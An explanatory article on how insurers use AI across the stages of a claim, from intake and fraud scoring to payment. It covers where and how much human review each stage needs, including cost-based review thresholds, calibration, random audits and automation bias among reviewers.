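# Human oversight of AI at each stage of an insurance claim

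## What happens to an insurance claim, and where does AI act on it?

An insurance claim is a request for payment under an insurance policy after a loss. Before paying, the insurer must establish what happened, whether the policy covers it and how much it owes. Traditionally, a claims handler (called an adjuster in the US), who is the insurer's employee or agent, investigates the claim and decides what to pay. Insurers now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort claims, estimate damage, flag possible fraud, recommend decisions, release payments and predict which claims will end in court.

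A claim is a series of decisions, and how much human oversight each one needs depends on the harm a mistake would do. A claim sent to the wrong desk is delayed a little, but an honest claimant investigated for fraud may wait much longer for the money and may never learn why. Insurers therefore have to settle the claim's decision architecture, which sets out who or what decides at each step, on what information, within what limits, and with what checks and records.

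### One car accident, step by step

In a common case, a driver brakes late at a traffic light and hits the car in front. That car needs a new bumper, and its driver has a sore neck. She claims for both from the other driver's insurer.

The claim opens with her first report, which insurers call the first notice of loss. A call-centre employee or insurance agent used to record who was involved, where and when, and decide which documents to ask for. Chatbots now guide some claimants through the report, and language models (systems that process and write text) extract facts from the documents that follow. The *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025), by the European Union's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, cites such chatbots and the automatic checking of invoices and images as examples of what AI can do for claims. If the intake record leaves out her sore neck,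 every later step relies on incomplete information.

The next stage is triage, when the insurer decides which handler gets the claim and how quickly. A team leader used to read the new files and share them out. A scoring model can now do this by comparing the claim with thousands of old ones and estimating, for example, the chance that it will be expensive. The insurer sets a routing threshold, the score or amount above which a claim goes to a person, and an injury would probably put this claim above it. *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) reported that 44 of 194 US home insurers used AI for triage. In an earlier survey, 58 of 193 car insurers used it to assign claims.

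At the coverage check, the handler establishes whether the policy was in force on the day, whether it covers this driver and this car, and what limits and exclusions apply. Because the claimant is not the policyholder, the handler must also decide who was at fault. Insurers used database lookups to answer the simple questions long before AI. Language models can find the relevant clauses in a long policy and summarise witness statements, but handlers still usually take a disputed clause to a supervisor or a lawyer for interpretation.

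An appraiser who inspected the car, or a repair shop, used to estimate the damage. Now the claimant can upload photographs, and an image model trained on pictures of earlier damage identifies the broken parts and estimates the cost. A photograph can't show a cracked bracket behind the bumper. The neck injury is harder still to price. The handler reads medical records and bills, weighs lost wages and pain, and sometimes also considers a model's estimate. Car insurers had gone much further than home insurers in using AI for these tasks. Gaffney counted 55 car insurers and 36 home insurers that used AI on images to estimate losses, and 50 car insurers and 2 home insurers that used it to determine settlement amounts.

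Meanwhile the insurer sets a reserve, the money it puts aside to cover the claim's expected cost. A handler might enter $3,000 for the car and $8,000 for the neck injury on the first day, then revise both as bills arrive. Actuaries set further reserves for whole groups of claims. Severity models, which predict a claim's final cost, can now propose the claim's reserve. The reserve is not an offer, and the claimant does not normally see it, but it can affect her if the handler starts to treat it as a ceiling in negotiation.

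Insurers screen for fraud throughout the claim. Handlers traditionally used experience and lists of warning signs to decide which claims to refer to the special investigation unit, the insurer's team for suspected fraud. Scoring models now make many of these referrals. At least 50 of the home insurers in Gaffney's survey used AI mainly for this purpose, and 26 used it to look for organised crime rings. Other tools check whether photographs and documents are genuine. In the *State of Insurance Fraud Study* by Verisk, which sells services to insurers, 65% of insurers used detection tools from outside vendors and 44% relied on manual review. An honest claim that a model marks as suspicious is called a false positive.

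The insurer then decides whether to pay in full, pay less or refuse. A handler decides claims up to a fixed amount, and a supervisor decides larger ones. An adverse decision denies, reduces or delays what the claimant asked for, so an offer of $4,000 for her neck injury is adverse if she asked for $8,000. AI can recommend a decision to the handler, or approve a small claim without a handler. In Gaffney's 2023 survey, only a couple of home insurers were even researching AI for approving or denying claims.

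Payment is a short, separate step. Finance staff traditionally confirmed the payee, the bank details and the amount before releasing the money. Payment software can now do this as soon as it receives approval from a handler or a model.

If the claimant thinks the offer is too low, she can argue with the handler, complain to a regulator, or hire a lawyer and sue. Claims managers and defence lawyers decide whether to settle and for how much. Litigation prediction uses models to estimate whether a claimant will hire a lawyer or sue, or how a lawsuit will end and what it will cost. The prediction can come in the first days of a claim, before any dispute, so it can influence how the insurer treats her from the start.

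If the claimant had gone to her own insurer for the repair, that insurer could have paid for it and then recovered the money from the late-braking driver's insurer, a process known as subrogation. Among home insurers, 44 companies used AI for subrogation, the same number that used it for triage.

Most of these tools do a single job. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* reports that the rating agency AM Best separates predictive AI, which includes fraud scoring and claims triage, from generative AI and from agents. An agent carries out a series of steps by itself, so it could run several stages of a claim. For example, it might request a missing invoice, update the file and order the payment. European insurers have shown limited interest in using agents this way, particularly where customers are involved, according to *Generative AI EU Market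 Survey*, a law firm summary by Mitton and Smith (2026).

### Support, augmentation and automation

The same model can leave a handler with all of the decision or none of it. US regulators have words for the difference. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of state insurance regulators, defines three degrees of AI involvement in a draft questionnaire for examining insurers, NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026):

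- Support: the system provides information but does not suggest a decision or action.
- Augmentation: the system suggests an answer or advises a person who is making a decision.
- Automation: the system works without human intervention.

For the damaged bumper, AI used as support would outline the dents in the photographs. Under augmentation, it would propose a payment of $2,400, which the handler would accept or change. Under automation, the insurer would send the $2,400.

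A person is *in the loop* if they approve each decision before it takes effect, and *on the loop* if they monitor many automated decisions and step in when needed. Support and augmentation normally have a person in the loop. Automation has at most a person on the loop, and may have no one monitoring it.

The NAIC's terms don't match the loop terms exactly, because the NAIC's describe what the system does and the loop terms describe what a person does. If a handler reads a fraud score and decides whether to refer the claim, the model supports or augments a human decision. If the insurer sends every claim scoring above 80 straight to the special investigation unit, it has automated the referral, even though an investigator will later assess the claim, and the claimant is already waiting by then. A label for the whole system can hide the automated referral, so classifying each decision separately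 is safer.

These labels also affect reporting. The NAIC draft treats models that augment or automate decisions about consumers as having direct consumer impact, but excludes models that support those decisions. More than 60% of the image models in Gaffney's survey counted as support, although a model that puts a price on damage comes close to suggesting an answer. The draft uses "adverse consumer outcome" only for decisions that both harm a consumer and break insurance rules, so a correct and lawful refusal is an adverse decision but not an adverse consumer outcome.

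In straight-through processing, a claim goes from report to payment with no human step. An insurer might allow this when the policy is in force, the fraud score is low, the amount is small and nobody is injured. A claim that fails any of these tests goes to a handler. A claim for the bumper alone might qualify, but the sore neck means the whole claim would go to a handler.

### The duty to handle claims promptly and fairly

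The insurer remains responsible for the result whichever arrangement it chooses. US states have laws against unfair claims settlement practices, many of them based on an NAIC model law. These laws generally require an insurer to reply promptly, investigate reasonably before refusing a claim, explain a refusal, and attempt a fair settlement once its liability is reasonably clear.

State regulators enforce the rules by examining insurers' files and conduct. For example, the Florida House of Representatives' *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026) explains that property insurers in the state must keep a claims-handling manual, which the regulator can ask to see, and that penalties under the insurance code range from fines to loss of authorisation. Policyholders may also be able to sue for bad faith if an insurer unreasonably handles or refuses a valid claim, and recover more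 than the claim itself. The woman with the sore neck is not the policyholder, so in most states she could not bring such a suit herself.

AI most obviously helps with promptness, because faster routing and document review can shorten the time a claim takes to resolve. In the US, that time averages 22.3 days for a car claim and about 23.9 days for a home claim, according to figures in Claims Journal's *AI Is Reshaping Insurance* (2026). Promptness is only part of the duty, though, and an insurer that refuses a claim within minutes without a reasonable investigation has still handled it unfairly.

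### How many insurers use AI on claims?

Published figures for AI use among insurers range from 14% to 80%, mostly because the surveys count different things. The high figures come from the NAIC's surveys, whose totals include insurers that are only planning or exploring the use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) brings these surveys together. Figures for current use are lower. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) reported that 70% of car insurers used AI in claims, and Gaffney put the figure for home insurers at 54%.

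The low figures come from the consultancy WTW, whose survey results Carrier Management (2026) published in March. WTW asked about particular uses of advanced analytics. It surveyed only 59 property and casualty insurers (those covering property, vehicles and liability) in the United States and Canada, according to Insurance Business' *Analytics investment pays off for P&C insurers*, so the 14% with straight-through processing is about eight companies.

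| Survey | Sample | What it counts | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC car insurance, 2021 | 193 insurers | Using, planning or exploring AI | Claims 80%, fraud detection 58% | Cole and colleagues |
| NAIC home insurance, 2022–23 | 194 insurers | Using, planning or exploring AI | Claims 60%, fraud detection 55% | Cole and colleagues |
| NAIC health insurance, 2025 | 93 insurers | Using, planning or exploring AI | Claims decisions 54%, fraud detection 65% | Cole and colleagues |
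| WTW, 2026 | 59 insurers | Current use of advanced analytics | Fraud detection 33%, severity 29%, triage 25%, straight-through processing 14% | Carrier Management |

The NAIC's samples are larger, and state regulators ran the home and health surveys under their legal powers to examine insurers, so the answers should not come only from enthusiasts. But the NAIC surveys cover mainly large companies, and the car survey predates the wide business use of language models. WTW's figures are more recent and correspond more closely to the steps of a claim. Insurance-Canada.ca's *Insurers using advanced analytics and AI report strong returns on investment* (2026) reports that WTW's respondents expected fraud detection and severity assessment to reach 65–70% within two years, and that another 36% of insurers planned to introduce straight-through processing. These figures describe intentions, so they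 deserve less weight than figures on current use.

Broader surveys measure how common AI is in insurance, but not what it does to a claim. *AI now mainstream at North American insurers* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the rating agency Moody's found two-thirds of North American insurers and brokers had AI in production across core operations, though most did not consistently track the returns. In Europe, EIOPA (2026) surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds used generative AI, which produces content such as text or images, but most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Internal tools, including software that extracts data from invoices and medical reports, made up 64% of the reported uses.

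Survey answers also depend on the respondent's seniority. In a BlackRock survey of 463 insurance executives, top executives saw more AI progress than the level below them did, by 22 points (Insurance Business, *Insurance C-suites see far more AI progress than senior managers do*, 2026). WTW's answers came from senior executives, so even its modest figures may be somewhat too high. On the present evidence, most large insurers use AI somewhere in claims, usually to inform or advise a handler, and far fewer let it take a claim all the way to payment.

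### How health claims differ

The car was already damaged when the claim began, but a health insurer may decide whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the US health policy research organisation KFF, distinguishes this step, called prior authorization, from claims review, which often takes place after treatment and settles whether and how much the insurer pays. Insurers can also review care while it is under way. If the insurer refuses in advance, the patient may go without treatment, whereas a car owner with some savings can repair the bumper first and dispute the payment later.

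Many of these decisions also depend on medical necessity, a judgement about whether the patient needs the treatment. Other checks are administrative, such as whether the plan excludes a service, and health insurers have long automated some of them because they process millions of claims a year. Some hospitals also use AI to prepare claims, and some patients use it to draft appeals, according to KFF. Federal law requires employer health plans to give members a "full and fair" review, but regulators have not yet explained what that requires when an insurer uses AI.

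Health insurers report using AI far more often to approve prior authorization requests than to deny them. Of the 93 companies in the NAIC's survey, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) lists 52 that reported using AI for approvals in their individual plans and 9 that reported using it for denials.

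## How much human involvement does a stage need?

Health insurers have good reason to prefer using AI on approvals, because a mistaken approval costs them only money. At other stages of a claim, too, the amount of human involvement needed depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as the model's accuracy. A model that is wrong on one claim in fifty may be good enough to sort incoming files but far too unreliable to refuse injury claims.

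### What makes an error serious

How much human involvement a stage needs depends partly on who bears the loss from an error and how large it is for them. If an image model prices the damaged bumper $300 too high, the insurer loses $300, a small amount when spread across thousands of claims. If a model wrongly refuses the neck injury claim, the injured driver loses $8,000 and has no other claims to spread the loss over. The harm can also exceed the claim amount. Someone who can't pay for a repair may lose the use of the car, and then a job that depends on it.

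Some errors do no lasting damage because the insurer can undo them. It can raise a reserve later or reassign a file. It can also reverse a denial, but only after somebody notices the mistake, and often nobody does. A claimant who receives $4,000 for an injury worth $8,000 may not know what similar injuries usually settle for, and few claimants report an overpayment. A claimant whose payment goes to the wrong bank account will call within days, but by then the money may be gone.

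Software also repeats its errors. If a handler misreads a policy clause, only that handler's files are wrong, but the same error in a model affects every claim under that policy until someone corrects it. If software left $15 of sales tax out of each repair estimate, the error would be too small to justify reviewing any single claim, but over 100,000 claims the insurer would underpay by $1.5 million.

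Human review also has drawbacks, including delay. Although an extra day hardly matters in an injury negotiation that will take months, it matters a great deal to a family living in a hotel after a house fire. Sending every claim to a person would therefore harm some claimants.

The insurance consultancy Datos Insights uses a similar list in *AI Oversight Isn’t a Yes-or-No Question*. Its seven dimensions are reversibility, the unequal consequences of different errors, customer impact, the volume and speed of decisions, regulatory exposure, the need for explanation, and the insurer's own experience with AI. The consultancy warns against both too much and too little oversight, but its article gives no method for weighing the dimensions against each other.

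The table below compares the stages of a typical claim. Its entries are judgements, and any of them could be different for a large or unusual claim.

| Stage | Who bears an error | Likely size | Can the insurer undo it? | Will anyone notice? | Which claims share a fault | Cost of waiting for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Claimant | Small at first, can grow | Yes, until a decision relies on it | Often, if the claimant sees the record | All that use the same form or chatbot | Low |
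| Triage | Claimant, through delay | Small | Yes | Usually, once a handler opens the file | All in the same queue | Low to moderate |
| Coverage check | Claimant or insurer | Up to the whole claim | Yes, before the decision goes out | Seldom, without knowledge of the policy | Every policy with the same clause | Moderate |
| Damage estimate | Claimant if low, insurer if high | Tens to thousands of dollars | Usually, before the repair | Low estimates often, high ones rarely | Every similar car or roof | Moderate |
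| Reserve | Insurer | Large in total | Yes | Yes, as bills arrive | Whole groups of claims | Very low |
| Fraud flag | Honest claimant | Delay and distress, sometimes the whole claim | Partly, since lost time is gone | Rarely | People who resemble earlier suspects | Low before an investigation starts |
| Approval | Insurer | The amount overpaid | Sometimes | Rarely | Every claim that passes the same test | High |
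| Denial or reduction | Claimant | Up to the whole claim, plus knock-on losses | Partly, on appeal | Only if the claimant objects | Every claim that fails the same test | Moderate |
| Payment | Insurer or claimant | The whole payment | Often not | Quickly, if the money goes astray | All in the same payment run | High |
| Litigation prediction | Claimant | A lower or slower offer | Rarely, after settlement | Almost never | People who resemble earlier litigants | Very low |

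When a fraud flag or litigation prediction is wrong, the claimant bears the consequences but is unlikely to discover the error, so complaints give the insurer little idea of how often these models are wrong. A damage estimate that is too low usually comes to light when the repair shop takes off the bumper and asks for more money, but one that is too high may never be noticed.

General frameworks can leave out such details. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) matches forms of oversight to levels of risk. Its example for financial fraud detection is a person on the loop, who can monitor and step in periodically without slowing operations. That may suit a blocked card payment, which the customer can often release with a text message, but a claimant whose file goes to the special investigation unit has no such quick remedy.

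### Which part of the work to automate

A stage seldom needs the same degree of automation throughout. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that machines can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set each function anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic.

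For the bumper, an insurer could fully automate collecting photographs and pricing, let the model propose the payment, and have a handler release the money. For fraud, it might instead have software search for links between claims and score them, while an investigator decides whether to refer the claim and what to tell the claimant. In the NAIC's terms, support covers gathering and analysis, augmentation extends to the decision, and automation extends to the action.

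Parasuraman and colleagues judged a design mainly by its effect on human performance, and secondarily by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its decisions. They put human performance first because automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. A handler who used to inspect cars and now approves estimates has a different job, and after a few years without inspecting cars may find it harder to recognise a bad estimate.

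The four functions refined an older scale by Sheridan and Verplank, which has ten levels from fully manual to fully automatic. An extract on the STS Roundtable site objects that full automation remains the implied goal even after this refinement, and that a single scale only represents situations where more automation means less human control. Claims work includes many situations where it doesn't. For example, a handler whose software has measured every dent and found comparable repairs can challenge a repair shop's bill more effectively than a handler with only the paper file. The objection applies more to the ten-level scale than to the four functions, which still help an insurer identify where a person must decide.

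People also need the means to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that reduces the risks of an AI system, in which people monitor the system and intervene when necessary. To intervene, a person must understand the problem and have the power to change the outcome. A supervisor whose dashboard shows payments only after they have left the bank may understand the problem and still be unable to stop it.

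Gaube and colleagues also separate real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which examines many outputs together and may lead to retraining or redesign. A further layer enforces legal and contractual duties. A handler reviewing one estimate could easily overlook the missing $15 of sales tax, but an analyst who compares a month of estimates with the final repair bills should find it.

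### When a review is worth its cost

For a single claim, four numbers determine whether a human review pays:

- p is the chance that the AI is wrong.
- C is the cost if the error stands.
- d is the chance that a reviewer corrects the error.
- k is the cost of the review, including the harm from delay.

Without a review, the expected cost is p × C. With a review, the insurer always incurs k, and the error survives only if the reviewer misses it, so the expected cost is k + p × (1 − d) × C. The review pays when it lowers the expected cost, which happens when

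p × d × C > k

Dividing both sides by d × C gives the routing threshold. A person should review the claim if p is above k / (d × C).

Suppose a review costs $40 and the reviewer corrects 80% of errors. If the likely error is a $300 overpayment, review is worth its cost when the model's error rate is above 40 / (0.8 × 300), or 16.7%. If the likely error is a wrongful denial that costs the claimant $8,000, the threshold is 40 / (0.8 × 8,000), or 0.625%. A model with a 15% error rate could therefore approve the small payments without review, but the denials would still need a reviewer even if the model were wrong only 1% of the time.

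In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove a simpler version of this rule, assuming that passing a decision to a person always avoids the error. An AI system should then act alone only if its chance of being correct is at least 1 − k / C. That minimum is 75% when an error costs four times as much as a review, and 99.5% for the $8,000 denial.

Reviewers miss some errors. Suppose they correct only 20%, perhaps because they have two minutes per file. The error rate above which a denial warrants review then rises from 0.625% to 2.5%, so fewer denials go to a person, although claimants are no safer than before. Among 10,000 denials with a 2% error rate, good reviewers would correct 160 of the 200 errors, while weak reviewers would correct 40, saving claimants $320,000 but costing $400,000.

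Those denials still need review. Raising d from 0.2 to 0.8 would be worth another $96 per claim (0.02 × 0.6 × $8,000), so the insurer can afford to more than double its spending on each review if the money buys better checking. If better checking is impossible, the insurer needs a different safeguard, such as a ban on automated denials. The insurer can establish d only by measuring it, and results from experiments on reviewers vary widely. *READY or Not* (2026) therefore evaluates the human-review path as part of the system, instead of treating a case as safe once it reaches a person.

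Because the formula includes d, the claim most likely to be wrong is not always the best one to review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing which AI answers to check. The study used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and allowed 20% of them to be reviewed. Ranking by risk alone caught almost as many wrong answers as a ranking that also weighed how serious and how fixable each error was. But it caught only about 43 errors that the evidence could correct, compared with about 102 for the weighted ranking.

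In one detailed run, the weighted ranking left every answer that had overstated its scope unreviewed, because such errors are hard to repair. Across the runs, it also left more severe errors behind. The experiment simulated human repairs with fixed rules, so it did not measure how handlers would perform. Still, a claims department could make the same mistake by filling its review queue with arithmetic errors while disputed denials go out unreviewed. Those denials should go to a more skilled reviewer, whose d is higher.

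### Reviewers who overturn correct decisions

The formula so far assumes that a reviewer never makes things worse. In practice, a reviewer may refuse a valid claim that the AI would have paid, or pay one that it had rightly refused. Let f be the chance that a reviewer overturns a correct decision, and H the cost of doing so. A review then pays when

p × d × C > k + (1 − p) × f × H

and the threshold becomes (k + f × H) / (d × C + f × H). If reviewers overturn 1% of correct denials, and each time the insurer pays $8,000 that it did not owe, the threshold for the denial rises from 0.625% to about 1.9%. If they overturn 5%, it rises to about 6.5%. Even a small f has a large effect because most of the AI's decisions are correct, which gives reviewers many more chances to spoil a good decision than to repair a bad one.

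Human review improves accuracy only if reviewers are right more often than the model on the cases they review. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows this with a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. On the days sent for review, the model alone was right about 93% of the time. Reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. These reviewers were simulated and erred at random, whereas real claims handlers probably err more on difficult files. An insurer should therefore compare its handlers with the model on the claims it routes to them, because their record on easy claims would overstate their accuracy.

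Accuracy is also the wrong target when some errors do much more harm than others. In the river study, a missed warm day counted as 100 reviews and a false alarm as 3. An automatic rule adjusted for these weights, with no reviewers, reduced the average daily penalty to the equivalent of 0.596 reviews. The routing system that Yu and colleagues built reduced it to 0.567, but people had to review 44% of days. Similarly, insurers can let software pay a small claim without review if the evidence is slightly doubtful and a wrongful refusal would do more harm than an overpayment.

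### How a model passes a case to a person

Engineers call a model's ability to decline a case and pass it on the reject option. The usual starting point is a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970, under which the model answers only when the expected penalty for an error is lower than the penalty for declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example where the penalty is 0.2 for declining and 1 for an error. The model answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no if it is below 20%, and declines everything in between.

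Claims need separate cut-offs for approvals and denials because the two kinds of error cost different amounts. If the reviewer is always right, the river study's costs justify review above a 1% chance of error when the model predicts a safe day and above 33.3% when it predicts a dangerous one. In the claims example, the thresholds are 0.625% for the denial and 16.7% for the overpayment. A single cut-off, such as reviewing everything below 90% confidence, would send handlers too many approvals and far too few denials.

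*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, distinguishes two reasons a model may be unreliable, ambiguity and novelty. A claim for a sore neck is ambiguous because people with nearly identical medical records recover at different speeds and receive different settlements. A claim is novel if it differs greatly from the training data, such as the first claim for a damaged bumper on a new car with an unfamiliar type of sensor. More training examples would help with the bumper claim but may not help much with the neck claim.

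A model's confidence is a poor guide to novel claims. When Yu and colleagues applied their model to ten other river stations, its error rates ranged from 33.6% to 82.8%. Chow's rule, which relies on the model's confidence, sent only 8% to 36% of days to review. A separate check for unfamiliar data flagged every day at every station. Reviewing everything is safe if the insurer has enough good reviewers. It was also the cheapest option at eight of the ten stations, but only with reviewers who never erred and had unlimited time.

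Hendrickx and colleagues also describe filters that determine whether a case reaches the model. An insurer's rule that every injury claim goes to a handler is one such filter. This kind of rule is easy to explain and check, and it works with any model. But it can't account for how uncertain the model is about a particular claim, so it works best alongside a confidence threshold.

### Too few reviewers for the doubtful claims

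The thresholds assume that there are enough reviewers for every claim above them. If there aren't, the insurer should review claims in order of expected saving, p × d × C − k, starting with the largest, until it runs out of reviewers or the saving reaches zero. If some reviews take much longer than others, ranking claims by expected saving per hour of review is better.

Learning-to-defer methods estimate the reviewer's chance of being right as well as the model's. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) tested a version for fraud teams. One model estimated the risk of fraud, and another predicted how likely each analyst was to decide correctly. A scheduling program then assigned the alerts within each analyst's daily capacity. Without those limits, the best analyst would receive nearly every alert.

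The method cut the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average compared with the alternatives. But the bank account applications and the nine analysts were synthetic, so the correct answers were known in advance. Claims departments rarely have such answers. For example, nobody may ever establish what a neck injury was truly worth, so the insurer can't tell which handler is better at valuing one. The method does suit ordinary claims files in one respect, because it needs only one person's decision on each past case.

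The cost of review also changes from day to day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models a queue in which each case sent to an expert delays the cases behind it. The best threshold rises with the backlog, so a case must be more doubtful to justify a place in a long queue. After a hailstorm, for example, k might rise from $40 to $120, which would raise the threshold for the $8,000 denial from 0.625% to 1.875%.

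When the review queue in the model is full, the system has to use the AI's answer. Tests of the method used mathematics and medical exam questions, where this does no harm. In insurance, claims from a hailstorm would fill the queue, and many denials would then go out without human review. An insurer can avoid this by leaving doubtful claims open, paying any undisputed part and bringing in temporary handlers.

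### Whether the scores deserve trust

All these calculations depend on p. A model's scores are calibrated if they match the real frequencies, so that about 2% of the claims with a 2% predicted chance of error are decided wrongly. Scores can rank claims correctly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives a denial a 0.5% chance of being wrong when the real chance is 3%. The denial goes out without review, although a $40 review would have saved an expected $192.

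DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in a model's confidence, in either direction, raises the expected cost, because an overconfident model acts too often and an underconfident one wastes reviewers' time. They then tested eight language models on recorded human decisions such as loan approvals. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and a real accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments. An insurer that checks calibration only across all its claims could similarly miss that a model is overconfident on injury claims and underconfident on windscreen claims.

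When GPT-5-mini was told how much an error would cost and given more room to reason, it correctly chose between acting and escalating in 87.1% of cases, up from 64.7%. Newer models may be better at judging themselves, although in these tests larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

Very low thresholds are also hard to verify. In the river study, a trained risk estimator ranked the model's errors slightly better than plain confidence did, but it led to higher costs (0.567 per day against 0.416). Yu and colleagues had 1,195 past cases to train it on, and conclude that they would need a longer record to estimate risks near 1%. The denial threshold is even lower, at 0.625%. If auditors check 480 AI denials and find no errors, the real error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.625%.

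Error rates can also differ between steps of a single claim. A model might be good at deciding whether a claim is payable but bad at calculating the amount. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of AI on insurance claims, separately scores these two steps and the model's reading of individual policy rules. Insurers also need to measure errors separately for each step, since each may need a different threshold.

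Good calibration doesn't last by itself. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) note in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* that a model can get worse as its incoming data change, without any obvious failure, while measures such as processor and memory use look normal. A jump in car part prices could degrade a damage model in this way within months.

### Random checks on claims nobody reviewed

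An insurer finds out whether the AI was right only when somebody checks. Routing concentrates the checks on claims where the AI's confidence is low, so mistakes on high-confidence claims go uncorrected. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) describes this problem in online payments, where fraud analysts might review the 5% of purchases with low model confidence and never see the other 95%.

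The gap can perpetuate itself. Saketos and colleagues explain that a few lucky early results may make the AI look more reliable than it is on one type of case. The system then stops sending those cases to experts, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm starts with a pessimistic estimate of the AI's reliability and relaxes it only as completed reviews come in.

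A simpler remedy is to audit a random sample of the claims that no person reviewed. Suppose there are 50,000 such claims a year, and auditors recheck 1,000 and find 12 errors. The estimated error rate is 1.2%, or 600 errors a year, with a plausible range of roughly 350 to 1,050. If the auditors catch only 80% of errors, the real rate is closer to 1.5%. Either rate would be acceptable for $300 overpayments but much too high for $8,000 denials. Any denials issued without review therefore need a larger sample of their own, because a general sample might contain only a handful.

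Complaints can't replace the sample, because they come only from people who noticed a problem and had the energy to pursue it. The sample also catches faults shared by many claims, even when no single claim would justify a review. Rechecking 200 estimates at $40 each would cost $8,000 and could expose the $1.5 million tax error. Auditors should also recheck some of the reviewed claims, because an insurer otherwise can't estimate d and f for its own staff.

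### Whose losses count

C is the number that an insurer can most easily set in its own favour. In the $8,000 example, suppose one wrongly denied claimant in ten contests the decision and wins. The insurer pays the $8,000 it owed plus $5,000 in legal and handling costs. The other nine give up, and the insurer keeps $8,000 each time. If it counts only its own money, the insurer gains an average of $6,700 from each wrongful denial. C is then negative, so under the formula the insurer should never review a denial, however unreliable the AI is. With these amounts, wrongful denials would cost the insurer money only if more than about 62% of the claimants fought and won.

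The insurer bears the full cost of overpayments. If it doesn't also count claimants' losses, it will search hard for overpayments and barely look for errors that hurt claimants. This can happen even when the model is perfectly calibrated and nobody intends to be unfair.

A technical setting may hide the choice between wrongly rejecting honest applicants and missing fraud. In their main fraud scenario, Alves and colleagues treated rejecting an honest applicant as 5.7% as serious as accepting a fraudulent one. They derived this ratio from a standard performance target, not from measured harm to applicants. They also tried other ratios, each with a new team of simulated analysts. At a ratio of about 1%, the analysts wrongly rejected honest applicants in 30.2% of alerts and missed fraud in 0.3%. At 28.5%, wrongful rejections fell to 16.9% and missed fraud rose to 5.6%. The researchers designed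 each team to suit its ratio, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off, but real insurers face the same trade-off whenever they choose a fraud threshold.

An insurer owes the money on a valid claim, so it has no right to count an underpayment as a saving. C should therefore include the claimant's whole loss. EIOPA also includes harm to customers among its criteria for judging an AI system's impact. Fines and bad-faith damages bring the insurer's own costs closer to C, but only for errors that somebody discovers.

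Insurers may fairly object that counting every loss will lead to more reviews, which policyholders will pay for through higher premiums. That expense belongs in k, and it looks small beside the cost of a serious denial. A rough estimate of C is often enough. If the denial would cost between $4,000 and $20,000, the threshold lies between 1.25% and 0.25%. Few insurers could show that their model's error rate is that low, so in practice a person would review every such denial. For a patient who goes without treatment, or an honest claimant who spends months under suspicion, any dollar figure would be largely invented, so a fixed rule that a person decides is safer than a formula.

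## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Requiring a person to decide a claim protects claimants only if that person notices when the AI is wrong. In experiments, reviewers catch some of the AI's mistakes, sometimes most of them, but they miss others and also overturn good recommendations. Participants in the experiments described here were mostly law students, doctors and paid online workers. Claims handlers know their files better and usually have less time, so the results are a better guide to how review fails than to how often it would fail at an insurer.

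### Automation bias and the early critique

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the system gave no alert. For example, a handler might pay for a staged accident because the fraud score was low. It also leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, a handler might refuse a valid claim because the model misread a clause, even though the policy was open on the next screen.

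In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) used this research to criticise 41 laws, bills and other policy documents. Some restricted only decisions made "solely" by machine, so a nominal sign-off was enough to comply. Others relied on officials' discretion, or asked for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green found little evidence that people could do what these policies expected. People in studies still showed automation bias after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. US judges, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants and so detained more people.

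Green concluded that such policies create a false sense of security and shift blame from the leaders who choose a system to the staff who operate it, and that an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works before it adopts the algorithm. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, child welfare staff who used a risk score to help decide which families to investigate overrode many of its errors. Their task is more like a fraud referral than most of the others are.

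### People and AI together, compared with either alone

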